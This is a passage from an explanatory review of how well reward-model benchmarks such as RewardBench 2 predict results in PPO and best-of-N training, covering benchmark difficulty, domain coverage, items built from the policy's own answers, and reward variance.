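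Making benchmarks harder would probably improve these predictions the least. *RewardBench 2* already gives different scores to reward models that are equally useful in PPO, and harder items would mostly widen those gaps. The kind of difficulty may matter, however. Wen and colleagues found that the most predictive pairs for PPO were those with one of the best available answers and an average one. A strongly optimized policy writes mostly good answers, so its reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. For best-of-N, pairs of an average and a poor answer were more predictive.

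Broader coverage has more support, at least for selection. In the best-of-N experiments of Wen and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, while accuracy in the other categories reached at most 0.34. A benchmark without mathematics would have been a poor guide to choosing a reward model for a mathematics tutor. This pattern did not hold for PPO, where the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15. Adding another benchmark of the same type also brings little, since existing ones rank related reward models similarly. A new domain does not guarantee better predictions either, and the training comparison for Personalized RewardBench was too small to show any improvement.

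For training, items made from the policy's own answers look most promising, but the evidence conflicts. Wen and colleagues replaced the answers in RewardBench with answers from the policy itself. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64, while the correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error. Razin and colleagues found large differences between accuracy on the policy's answers and on other answers. The studies may disagree because they used different kinds of reward models. Wen and colleagues' models were trained with random label noise, which should make a model about equally unreliable on all answers, so it matters little whose answers are in the test. Razin and colleagues' models had learned from different kinds of answers, as published reward models have, which could explain why their accuracy depended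 heavily on whose answers they scored.

A public benchmark can't include answers from every policy, but it can supply prompts and a program that checks the answers, as the tests behind PPE's correctness set do. Developers can then generate answers with their own policy and build pairs from them. For open-ended prompts, they would have to pay for labels. Measuring reward variance requires no labels, only a few dozen answers per prompt and the reward model's scores for them. But high variance alone is not a good sign. One of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested had the highest variance for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the policies' true quality did not rise as much as that variance would suggest.

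Even these tests go out of date during training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that as the policy changes, the reward model has to score answers less and less like the ones it learned from. Developers would therefore need to repeat the tests with new answers from the policy as training continues.
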